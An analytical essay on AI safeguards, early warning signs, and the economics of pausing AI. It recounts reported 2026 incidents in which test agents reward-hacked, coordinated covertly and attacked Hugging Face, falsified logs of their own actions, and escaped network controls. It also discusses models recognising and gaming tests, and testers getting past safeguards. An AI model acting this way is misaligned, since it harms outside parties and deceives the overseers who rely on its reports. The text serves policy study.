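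Harmful requests are hard to block selectively because legitimate ones can look the same. For example, chemists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after studying the toxic parts of a snake's venom. The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A less sensitive classifier would block fewer legitimate requests but let more malicious ones through.

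Safeguards that block dangerous uses of a model can also block harmless ones. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and a second model for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time. The company says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier also interrupted more harmless programming.

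Checking who users are can recover some of the lost value. Anthropic lets everyone use its ordinary models to review code and look for flaws in their own software, but its safeguards may interrupt someone analysing malware or checking that an exploit works. From October, security professionals could apply to Anthropic for three levels of access, which included access to Mythos. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could also apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

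The main weakness of restricting access is that the dangerous ability still exists. A determined user might get past the safeguards. The AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer some individual hacking questions within hours, and after about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. The institute had not managed a complete long attack when Anthropic released the model. Paid outside testers spent around 1,000 hours on very similar safeguards without finding a method that worked for every task. Someone who stole the model could avoid the safeguards altogether. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities.

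Choosing trustworthy users also does little to stop a model from misbehaving on its own. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in July while authorized government safety testers were running it.

### Comparing the methods

The methods reduce danger in different ways. Narrow design mostly limits L, because the system can reach little. Filtering lowers the part of r that comes from misuse and barely changes N. Restricted release reduces both N and the number of people who might do harm.

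| Method | Effect on danger | Effect on delegated work (N) and value | Size where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | Lower L; r can fall below the human rate | N limited to one kind of work | Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
| Systems that only answer | Lower L if people reject bad advice; little change in misuse | Lower N, because people must carry out the work | Danger not measured; answers worth roughly $97 billion to US users in 2024 |
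| Filtering training text | Lower r for misuse that depends on rare facts | Little change, except perhaps in biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge down by a third (Chen and colleagues) or to chance on one test (O'Brien and colleagues) |
| Unlearning | Lower r until someone retrains the model | Little change | Biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%; general knowledge down one point |
| Restricted release | Lower r from misuse; L unchanged for those with access | Much lower N | About 150 organisations had Mythos Preview |
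| Switching to a weaker model | Lower r and L for misuse | Little change for most users; large loss for biologists | Hacking tasks completed: 5%, against 57% for Opus 4.8; over 95% of sessions unaffected |

Only the Waymo figure counts actual injuries. The others measure knowledge, access or success in a test, so they can't be converted directly into harm avoided. A one-third drop in hazardous knowledge might stop far more than a third of attacks if an attacker needs every missing fact, or almost none if the attacker can find those facts with a search engine.

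Developers can combine several of these methods. A model trained on filtered biology data, for example, would have less to reveal if someone got past its classifiers. Developers have fewer methods to combine against hacking, because filtering does so little there. Most of the protection has to come from controlling who can use the model and monitoring what they do with it.

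## Whether warnings and the cost of stopping arrive together

Monitoring a model protects people only if somebody will act on what it reveals. But convincing evidence of danger may appear only after people depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In Los Angeles, for example, a chemist traced smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s, after the city had grown up around driving.

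The dilemma can arise even when a technology's value and harm have different sources. By the time chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer, whole industries depended on these gases, which were used in fridges and spray cans. But a gas can cool food without destroying ozone, so manufacturers developed substitutes, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut back the old gases. The cost was mostly that of switching to the substitutes, and it turned out to be bearable.

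If the skill that makes a model a good programmer also makes it a good hacker, no substitute offers one without the other, and stopping means giving up the programming. Early testing would also help less than it could have with chlorofluorocarbons, which were as destructive to ozone in 1930 as in 1974. A good enough chemist could have discovered that danger before many people owned a fridge. An AI model that is too weak to be worth buying may also be too weak to do anything alarming, even in thorough tests.

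On the other hand, if value and danger rise together, a rising price is a warning. Anyone who expects next year's model to be worth much more can infer that it will be more dangerous, without waiting for an incident.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares several decades of cases and finds that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its strongest versions imply. Regulators did fairly well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as smoke from a new factory. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where a limited number of competent organisations could build in precautions. In the early 1970s, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments while they assessed the risks, then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. No industry depended on the results yet, so the pause caused little disruption.

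The harder cases involved newly discovered kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people use a technology, and technologies too diffuse to define. The article lists AI among the diffuse ones. But only a few companies train the leading models, which makes AI more like nuclear power. That advantage may not last, since downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones.

Collingridge also looked for signs that a technology would be hard to change, including large units, long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. AI data centres have most of these. But a data centre can run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one, so the investment ties people to AI in general more than to any particular model.

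### Which comes first?

Paul Christiano made a well-known case for economic value coming first in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He expected that an extremely powerful AI would be preceded by a slightly worse one that was already transforming the economy. He forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which is fast enough to be obvious.

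If Christiano is right, governments will have several years' notice that AI is powerful, but that isn't the same as evidence that it is dangerous. Stopping would also be extremely expensive for an economy growing at 19% a year because of AI.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI might have little visible effect on the economy before it became capable of killing everyone, because regulation and other obstacles can keep a technology out of housing or medicine for years without slowing laboratory research. He also expected more abrupt jumps in ability than Christiano did. They looked for a nearer-term question on which they disagreed, and chose whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a chance of about 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result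 favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress, but only modestly, since both men had thought it unlikely.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that economic output is the wrong thing to watch, because the point after which people could do little to prevent a disaster might come while growth looked ordinary. An AI that was very good at persuasion, hacking or AI research could shift power quickly even if it had barely affected farming or construction.

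If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes economically valuable, stopping will cause fairly little disruption, because few people will depend on the systems. But it will be hard to persuade people that a technology with little visible effect could be so dangerous.

If AI's value and danger come from the same capabilities, danger and economic dependence should grow together. But the order can vary by danger. Sexual image abuse appeared with AI tools that had hardly any economic value, while advanced hacking skill appeared in a model from a company already earning billions.

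### Models that no customer has used

Developers can test a model before any customer depends on it, when the public would lose only future benefits if it were shelved. But the developer's own staff may already be using it, and a model can be dangerous inside a laboratory, where it may have access to the developer's code, experiments and systems for checking other models. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, which can make it hard for staff to verify the oversight. A model could therefore weaken the tests of its successor before earning any revenue. Outsiders might see no unusual growth or incident until the successor was on sale.

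Stopping may also hurt the developer even when it has little effect on anyone else. A company that shelves its best model for six months could lose its lead over its rivals, and its engineers would work more slowly if they already rely on the model. The people deciding whether to stop would have the most to lose, and outsiders might not know that the model existed.

### When models recognise tests

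Laboratory tests give early warning only if models behave in them roughly as they would in real use. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well when it does. If its harm rate is otherwise *r*, testers will observe

Observed harm rate = r × (1 − a)

Suppose a model has a harm rate of 2% in real use, but recognises 20% of its tests and behaves harmlessly in those. Testers would see harm in 1.6% of runs. If its successor has a harm rate of 6% but recognises 90% of its tests, testers would see harm in 0.6% of runs. The company would report that harmful behaviour had fallen by more than half, even though it had tripled in real use.

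Testers could correct for this if they knew *a*. They would divide 0.6% by 0.1 to get the true rate of 6%. But if they thought the model recognised only 80% of its tests, they would divide by 0.2 and estimate 3%. A model's output doesn't always show whether it suspects a test, so *a* is hard to measure. Tests can also overstate the true rate if a model behaves worse when it thinks it is in an exercise, as GPT-6 Astra may have.

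A model's ability to recognise tests is itself a warning sign, because it undermines oversight. But it's an abstract one, and a government asked to give up billions of dollars may want to see actual harm. If models hide their worst behaviour in tests, that harm will appear only after people have started to depend on those models.

### What a weaker system would have to show

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes the conditions under which one kind of warning would always work. He considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. The developers would put it in an inner sandbox, a restricted computing environment, with an off-switch just outside. They would make this sandbox weak enough that any system with a worrying ability could escape. A much stronger outer sandbox would separate the off-switch from the rest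 of the world.

A system too weak to reach its off switch does the work it is given. If it becomes worryingly capable, it breaks out and switches itself off, and its developers also learn that they have passed a capability threshold.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that this would prevent anyone from ever building a dangerous system. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level for which four things hold:

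1. Any system at or above the lower level can escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers try a system between the two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
3. That system does escape immediately and press the switch.
4. People then immediately stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, developers always get a warning before they reach the dangerous level, and always heed it. Conitzer acknowledges that they are strong, and offers them mainly to show how hard it is to make such a scheme foolproof.

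Hardly anyone builds AI to seek its own shutdown, but similar conditions apply to ordinary warnings. A weaker system must have a detectable form of the danger, and developers must test it before they have the dangerous system. The weaker system must not hide what it can do, and people must stop when they see the result.

Large jumps in ability would break the second condition. Suppose warning behaviour begins at 80 on some scale of ability and danger begins at 100. If each new model is 10% better than the last, at least one will fall in between. If each is 50% better, a model at 79 could be followed by one at 118.5, and developers would miss the warning. Something like this can happen with individual skills, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview's exploit writing. Developers can reduce the problem by pausing training to test partly trained versions of a model.

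The fourth condition depends on people, and the response to the 2026 incidents is some evidence about whether it holds. Conitzer worries that after a shutdown, developers might simply strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. He also imagines a system that works well for years, until people depend on it heavily, and finally finds a way to switch itself off. The shutdown could then do great damage even though the safety device worked as designed.

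### When does stopping pay?

Value and danger can rise together without the case for stopping getting any stronger. Suppose that stopping AI development costs 1 unit in the first year, and that the cost doubles every year as people come to rely on it. Carrying on might lead to a loss of 100. Stopping pays when

p × D > C

where p is the estimated probability of the loss, D is its size and C is the cost of stopping. The table compares two ways the estimate might rise.

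| Year | Cost of stopping | Expected loss if the estimate rises quickly | Expected loss if it rises slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 (probability 0.5%) | 0.5 (0.5%) |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 (1.5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 3 | 4 | 3 (3%) | 2 (2%) |
| 4 | 8 | 10 (10%) | 4 (4%) |

With the fast-rising estimate, stopping pays in year four and not before. With the slow one it never pays, because the expected loss is always half the cost of stopping. Danger and value rise together in both cases, so what matters is which rises faster. If the estimated probability grows by a factor *a* each year and the cost of stopping by a factor *b*, and *a* is larger, stopping starts to pay after

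t = ln(C₀ / (p₀ × D)) / ln(a / b)

years, where C₀ and p₀ are the starting values. If the probability tripled every year while the cost doubled, this would take about 1.7 years, so stopping would pay in the third year. If *a* equals *b*, as in the slow case, the expected loss never catches up.

In the fast case, anyone who had known in year one that the estimate would reach 10% could have stopped then at a cost of 1 instead of 8, and avoided the risk that built up before the warning came.

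The answer changes if the possible loss also grows. Suppose it doubles each year, from 100 to 800, because more capable systems can do more damage. Even with the slowly rising probability, stopping breaks even in year two and is worth it in year three, when the expected loss is 8 and stopping costs 4.

It also matters who decides. A company that would bear the full cost of stopping but only a tenth of the disaster would carry on in all four years of the table, since even in the fast case its share of the disaster would be 1 and the cost of stopping 8. If its rivals would carry on regardless, stopping might also remove only a small part of the danger.

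### How much risk is growth worth?

The loss of 100 was an arbitrary number. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses economists' estimates of what people will pay to avoid death to compare extra growth with a risk of extinction. He starts from the view that big gains and extinction risk go together, because the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the one most likely to be deadly. In his simplest model, society should keep using AI until

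v = g / δ

Here g is the yearly growth that AI brings, δ is the yearly chance that it kills everyone, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI then costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption (1% × 6) and brings 10% growth, so it's worth continuing. At a 2% risk, the cost would be 12%, and society should stop at once. Evidence that doubled the estimated risk would reverse the decision.

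If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, how long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Under one standard assumption (logarithmic utility), society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after about 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction is 4%. In both cases, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so the case for stopping grows even if AI becomes no more dangerous.

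Medical progress weakens that case. In a second model, with a one-off risk, Jones finds that people for whom extra money quickly loses value as they get richer should accept a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. If AI also halved the death rate, they should accept a 29% chance. Stopping AI would then also mean losing the people it could have saved.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider the chance of extinction far worse. His models also leave out learning, so they can't show whether society should wait for better evidence.

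### The value of waiting

In a 1974 paper about developing natural land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if a decision can't be undone and better information is coming, it can be worth waiting even when acting now would bring a gain on average.

Suppose firms can adopt an AI system now but can never remove it once they do. It brings a benefit of 2 in the first year. After that it is either harmless and brings another 10, or harmful and causes a loss of 50. The chance that it's harmful is 10%, and researchers will know in a year whether it is.

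Adopting now has an expected value of 2 + 9 − 5 = 6. Waiting gives up the first year's 2 but avoids the expected loss of 5, so it's worth 9. If firms could remove a harmful system as soon as they found out, adopting now would be worth 11, so they shouldn't wait. If researchers could learn nothing until firms used the system, waiting would be worth only 4.

The case for waiting depends on whether people can undo the adoption of AI and whether they can learn about its harm without adopting it first. A pause can also be hard to undo if a country loses its lead or its best researchers during it.

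### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that raises growth across the economy but may turn out to have disastrous uses. They assume that damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, which is close to a mathematical version of the claim that AI's value and danger come from the same capabilities. They conclude that if the damage is large, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly.

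In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology of quality Q_O or a new one of quality Q_N. The two improve at yearly rates g_O and g_N. There is a probability μ that the new technology has a disaster in store, which would then strike at an average rate of λ a year. Every sector using the technology would suffer damage worth *d* times its output, and with probability η it would be unable to switch back. If ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and both technologies suit the sector equally well, it should adopt the new one only if

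Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by what the sector would lose from then on.

The surprising result comes from the last term. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, and permanent damage grows at the rate the new technology improves. If that rate is 2.6% a year, damage that starts at 1 unit a year has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If the rate is 3.8%, the present value is 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038), or 500.

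Using the rest of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative figures, we can calculate the gain and expected loss from adoption in a sector where damage would be three times output, after 20 years without a disaster. At the slower growth rate, adopting would raise this year's output by 13% of what the old technology produces, with an expected loss of 44% on the same base. At the faster rate, the gain would be 43% and the expected loss about 310%. The gain more than triples, but the expected loss grows sevenfold. In their own simulation, adoption should take about 40 years at the slower rate and almost 60 at the faster one.

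These are illustrations, not forecasts. They set the initial chance of disaster at 20%, twice the median expert estimate of existential risk in one survey, because they also wanted to include lesser harms. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption. The right speed of adoption therefore depends on the size of the damage as well as on the relationship between value and danger.

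Companies adopting a technology also tend to move too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They may start in the wrong sectors too. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could badly harm democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

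In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20% to about 8% over 20 years. That makes sense for a technology with one fixed hidden flaw, but it fits AI poorly because developers keep replacing AI systems with more capable ones. Twenty years without a disaster from weak systems would be little reassurance about a much stronger one.

### Learning about harm by using AI

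Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anybody adopts the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this assumption matters a lot. In Gans's model, people learn about AI's harms only by using it. If AI is harmful and 30% of the economy adopts it, there is a 30% chance of discovering the harm in the first period.

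Suppose full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each of two periods. With probability μ, AI also does damage *d*, which is larger than the benefit. If people can abandon AI after the first period, adopting it everywhere is worthwhile when

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0

where β is the weight they give to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit of carrying on if AI proves harmless.

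Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25%. With learning, it is worthwhile up to about 39%, because adoption gives people both output and information they would not get by waiting.

The answer changes if adoption is permanent. When the chance of harm is 20%, people who couldn't learn anything should adopt AI everywhere, but those who can learn should begin with about 69% of the economy and expand if they find no harm. When the chance is 26%, people who couldn't learn should avoid AI altogether, while those who can should try it in about 47%. Gans compares the effects of learning on early adoption like this:

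| How people learn | If they can undo adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster or unchanged for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

In this table, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI without any further information.

Gans is concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. A laboratory can't easily find out how millions of students will change their habits once AI can write their essays, so he makes a good case for learning about such harms through early use. The argument doesn't extend to a disaster that nobody survives, or one that leaves people unable to switch the systems off, because they couldn't act on what they had learned. It is also weaker for rare harms, which even wide adoption may not reveal in time.

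Laboratory evidence would weaken the link between warnings and dependence on AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies a kind of "beta testing" that, as Gans points out, can reveal harm without real adoption. For dangers like hacking, which researchers can study on isolated computers, such tests may provide much of the evidence people need. The tests would be less reliable if models could recognise them.

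### The shrinking ability to turn back

In Gans's model, people either can or can't undo adoption. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that they lose this ability gradually. Like Gans, he assumes that people learn about harms by letting the industry grow. But a growing industry also gains money, employees and sympathetic voters, which it can use to block regulation, so a government may no longer be able to act by the time it knows what to do.

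Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. If he is right, the economic cost is only part of what makes stopping difficult, because lawmakers who voted for a ban might lose their seats even if it benefited the country as a whole.

He suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to resist it. Governments could also keep the richest AI companies separate from those that employ the most people, so that no single firm has both kinds of influence. Neither step requires proof that AI is dangerous, so governments could take both while the evidence is still weak.

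*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues more broadly that governments should build the capacity to regulate transformative AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. A business could also prepare by keeping enough trained staff to run its payroll without AI, much as a hospital keeps a generator. This would cost money every year, but it would make switching off a dangerous model much less disruptive. In the four-year example with the slow-rising estimate, measures that cut the cost of stopping by more than half would make stopping worthwhile in every year, even if the warnings did not improve.

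## What happened after the warnings of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record. The year is therefore a small test of the claim that evidence of danger appears just as stopping becomes expensive.

### The attack on Hugging Face

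In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published at the end of August.

On 8 July, OpenAI began an experiment to test the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI called "highly-persistent". OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Many of these agents had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

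The agents' apparent motive was to score well. They had found an improper way to get the answers, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, and METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check they expected.

This was reward hacking on a large scale, and it fits the common-cause version of the claim well. A customer who assigns a week-long job wants an agent that keeps trying when blocked and can divide work with others. The agents in July did both. They gave one another assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR also found agents that recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

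METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. In roughly 7% of the records that METR evaluated, the agents had falsified some of their own actions, though always on a small scale. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admit that while negotiating edits they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

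Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He was more worried that within six to twelve months, a more skilled group of agents with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei heads a rival company, and the period of his forecast runs until September 2027.

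One of METR's investigators was also alarmed, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. But skeptics of the danger could point out that hundreds of agents had run loose for days and done little harm.

### Warnings and money, month by month

| Month (2026) | Warnings | Money |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; Mythos 5 attacks a stranger's software project during a UK government test | The US data-centre boom enters its third year |
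| August | OpenAI reports a large advance in hacking skill in an unreleased model, Astra; METR describes the July attack | Anthropic reportedly plans to tell investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion |
| September | A model in training gets past OpenAI's block on internet access; OpenAI reviews its agents' behaviour on US government websites | Anthropic ends a quarter with $17.0 billion in revenue; OpenAI turns away new subscribers to its $200 plan |
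| October | OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents | Anthropic applies to sell shares to the public |
| November | METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier | Anthropic discloses about $895 billion in future spending commitments and raises $81 billion |

Two rising series are weak evidence that one depends on the other, because almost everything to do with AI grew in 2026. The pattern does appear to fit the timing claim, since most of the warnings came after companies had been building at great speed for two years.

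One of the models behind the July attack had no customers, and neither did the model that reached the internet in September during a training run. These warnings came early enough in each model's life that its developer could still have abandoned it fairly cheaply. But the industry had already grown so much that the warnings came too late to stop the data centres from being built.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. Slowing down then to study alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he says, provide plenty of useful evidence. If he is right, an early pause would have sacrificed little, but researchers would also have learned little from it, because both the sacrifice and the opportunity to learn grow as models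 become more capable.

That holds only if a pause is meant for research on the models. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws, train inspectors or set up an agency, none of which requires a dangerous model to study.

### What companies paused

OpenAI acted first, pausing some testing of Astra early in August and announcing a pause in some training of its newest models on 18 August (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. By 11 September, customers were using GPT-6 Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive personal plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports this and a staff meeting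 at which Altman discussed a voluntary slowdown with rival companies. Two days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had described the company's appeal for a slowdown.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and democratic governments agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

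Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

OpenAI's strictest pause came two weeks later. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the company's network controls and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run and then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its case for safety had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the new flaws they found, and resumed training on 1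 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was less than a week after it had announced the pause.

The US government wanted safeguards but no slowdown. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their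 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures could improve oversight, but none requires a company to delay or withdraw a model.

AI companies kept releasing new models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced that Anthropic would slow down. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November until at least January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough.

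Parekh lists the other steps. Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make later ones more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

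| Company | What it stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after US export controls | Customers' access to Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July |
| OpenAI | Some training of its newest models | Announced 18 August; end date unclear |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November |
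| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | From 30 November until its classifiers improve |

Only the June suspension took a model away from people who were using it, and Anthropic did that because of a government order, before the Hugging Face attack. Everything the companies chose to stop after July involved unreleased models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the November delay left the current products on sale.

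### The cost of withdrawing models

People often use "stopping AI" to mean either withdrawing the models already in use or choosing not to build the next ones, but the two cause losses for different people at different times.

Withdrawing a model hurts customers at once. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day, and its customers presumably get benefits worth more than that, or they would not pay. If all the leading AI companies switched off their models, businesses that had reorganised around AI would have to rebuild older ways of working.

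Withdrawing only the newest model costs much less, because customers can go back to the previous one. Suppose a firm gets $100 a day of benefit from the new model and $85 from the old one at the same price. Losing the new model costs it $15 a day. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to older Claude models or other companies' products, and the suspension lasted 19 days. It is therefore little evidence of what would happen if customers had no alternative.

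How much is lost by withdrawing a model depends heavily on whether older models share the danger. If only one release has the flaw, returning to the previous version may be enough, but if the flaw comes from how all the companies train agents, any replacement may have it too.

### The cost of not building

The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, comes closest to measuring the second cost. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he asks how different the US economy would be without the data-centre boom.

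He used FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff have used since 1996. He first estimated how far spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of this spending went on imports and ran the model to estimate the effect on jobs, output and interest rates.

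The boom by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Most of the reason is imports. If a company spends $100 on servers and $75 of that goes abroad, American production rises by only $25. The same arithmetic applied to the whole boom gives

1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%

Furman then added the rise in AI share prices, which makes shareholders richer, so they spend more. The combined effect was about 0.6% of GDP and 0.3 percentage points of unemployment. The GDP effect is about $200 billion a year, based on his figure of roughly $34 trillion for US GDP. If the boom ended and the share gains vanished, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower in the year after, which is well short of a recession.

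Furman calls this one model, not the definitive truth. The simulation assumes that people base their expectations on past patterns and not on what they see AI doing. It also treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse. A real crash might be worse, because frightened lenders can stop lending to firms that have nothing to do with AI.

Other ways of counting give much larger numbers. In September 2025, Furman himself calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. This is compatible with the later result because the earlier calculation covered all such investment, whether or not it was for AI, and did not subtract imports or what the same workers and money would otherwise have produced. Total spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is also far above either GDP effect, at about 2.5% of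 GDP or $840 billion a year. That figure indicates the sales that suppliers would lose, not the loss to the economy as a whole.

Much of the suppliers' loss would fall on foreign companies. About one percentage point of the extra 1.3% is spent on imported equipment. That amounts to over $300 billion a year in orders for chipmakers and other manufacturers in countries such as Taiwan. A calculation of American GDP leaves out their losses because GDP counts only domestic production.

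The larger omission is what AI will be able to do. Furman leaves out any gain in productivity, which he thinks has begun but is small and debatable. If better models would have cured a disease or doubled the output of laboratories, not building them means losing those benefits, which a simulation of spending can't measure. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who accepts that forecast will consider $200 billion a year a trivial part of the loss.

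Even so, Furman's figure is useful when combined with Jones's rule from the previous section, that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Under that rule, it would be worth permanently losing 0.6% of output to avoid a one-off extinction risk of 0.1%. People who think the next few models pose a higher risk than that cannot use a halt's effect on spending and share prices as a reason to reject it. They have to appeal to the lost benefits, or argue that a halt would not remove the risk.

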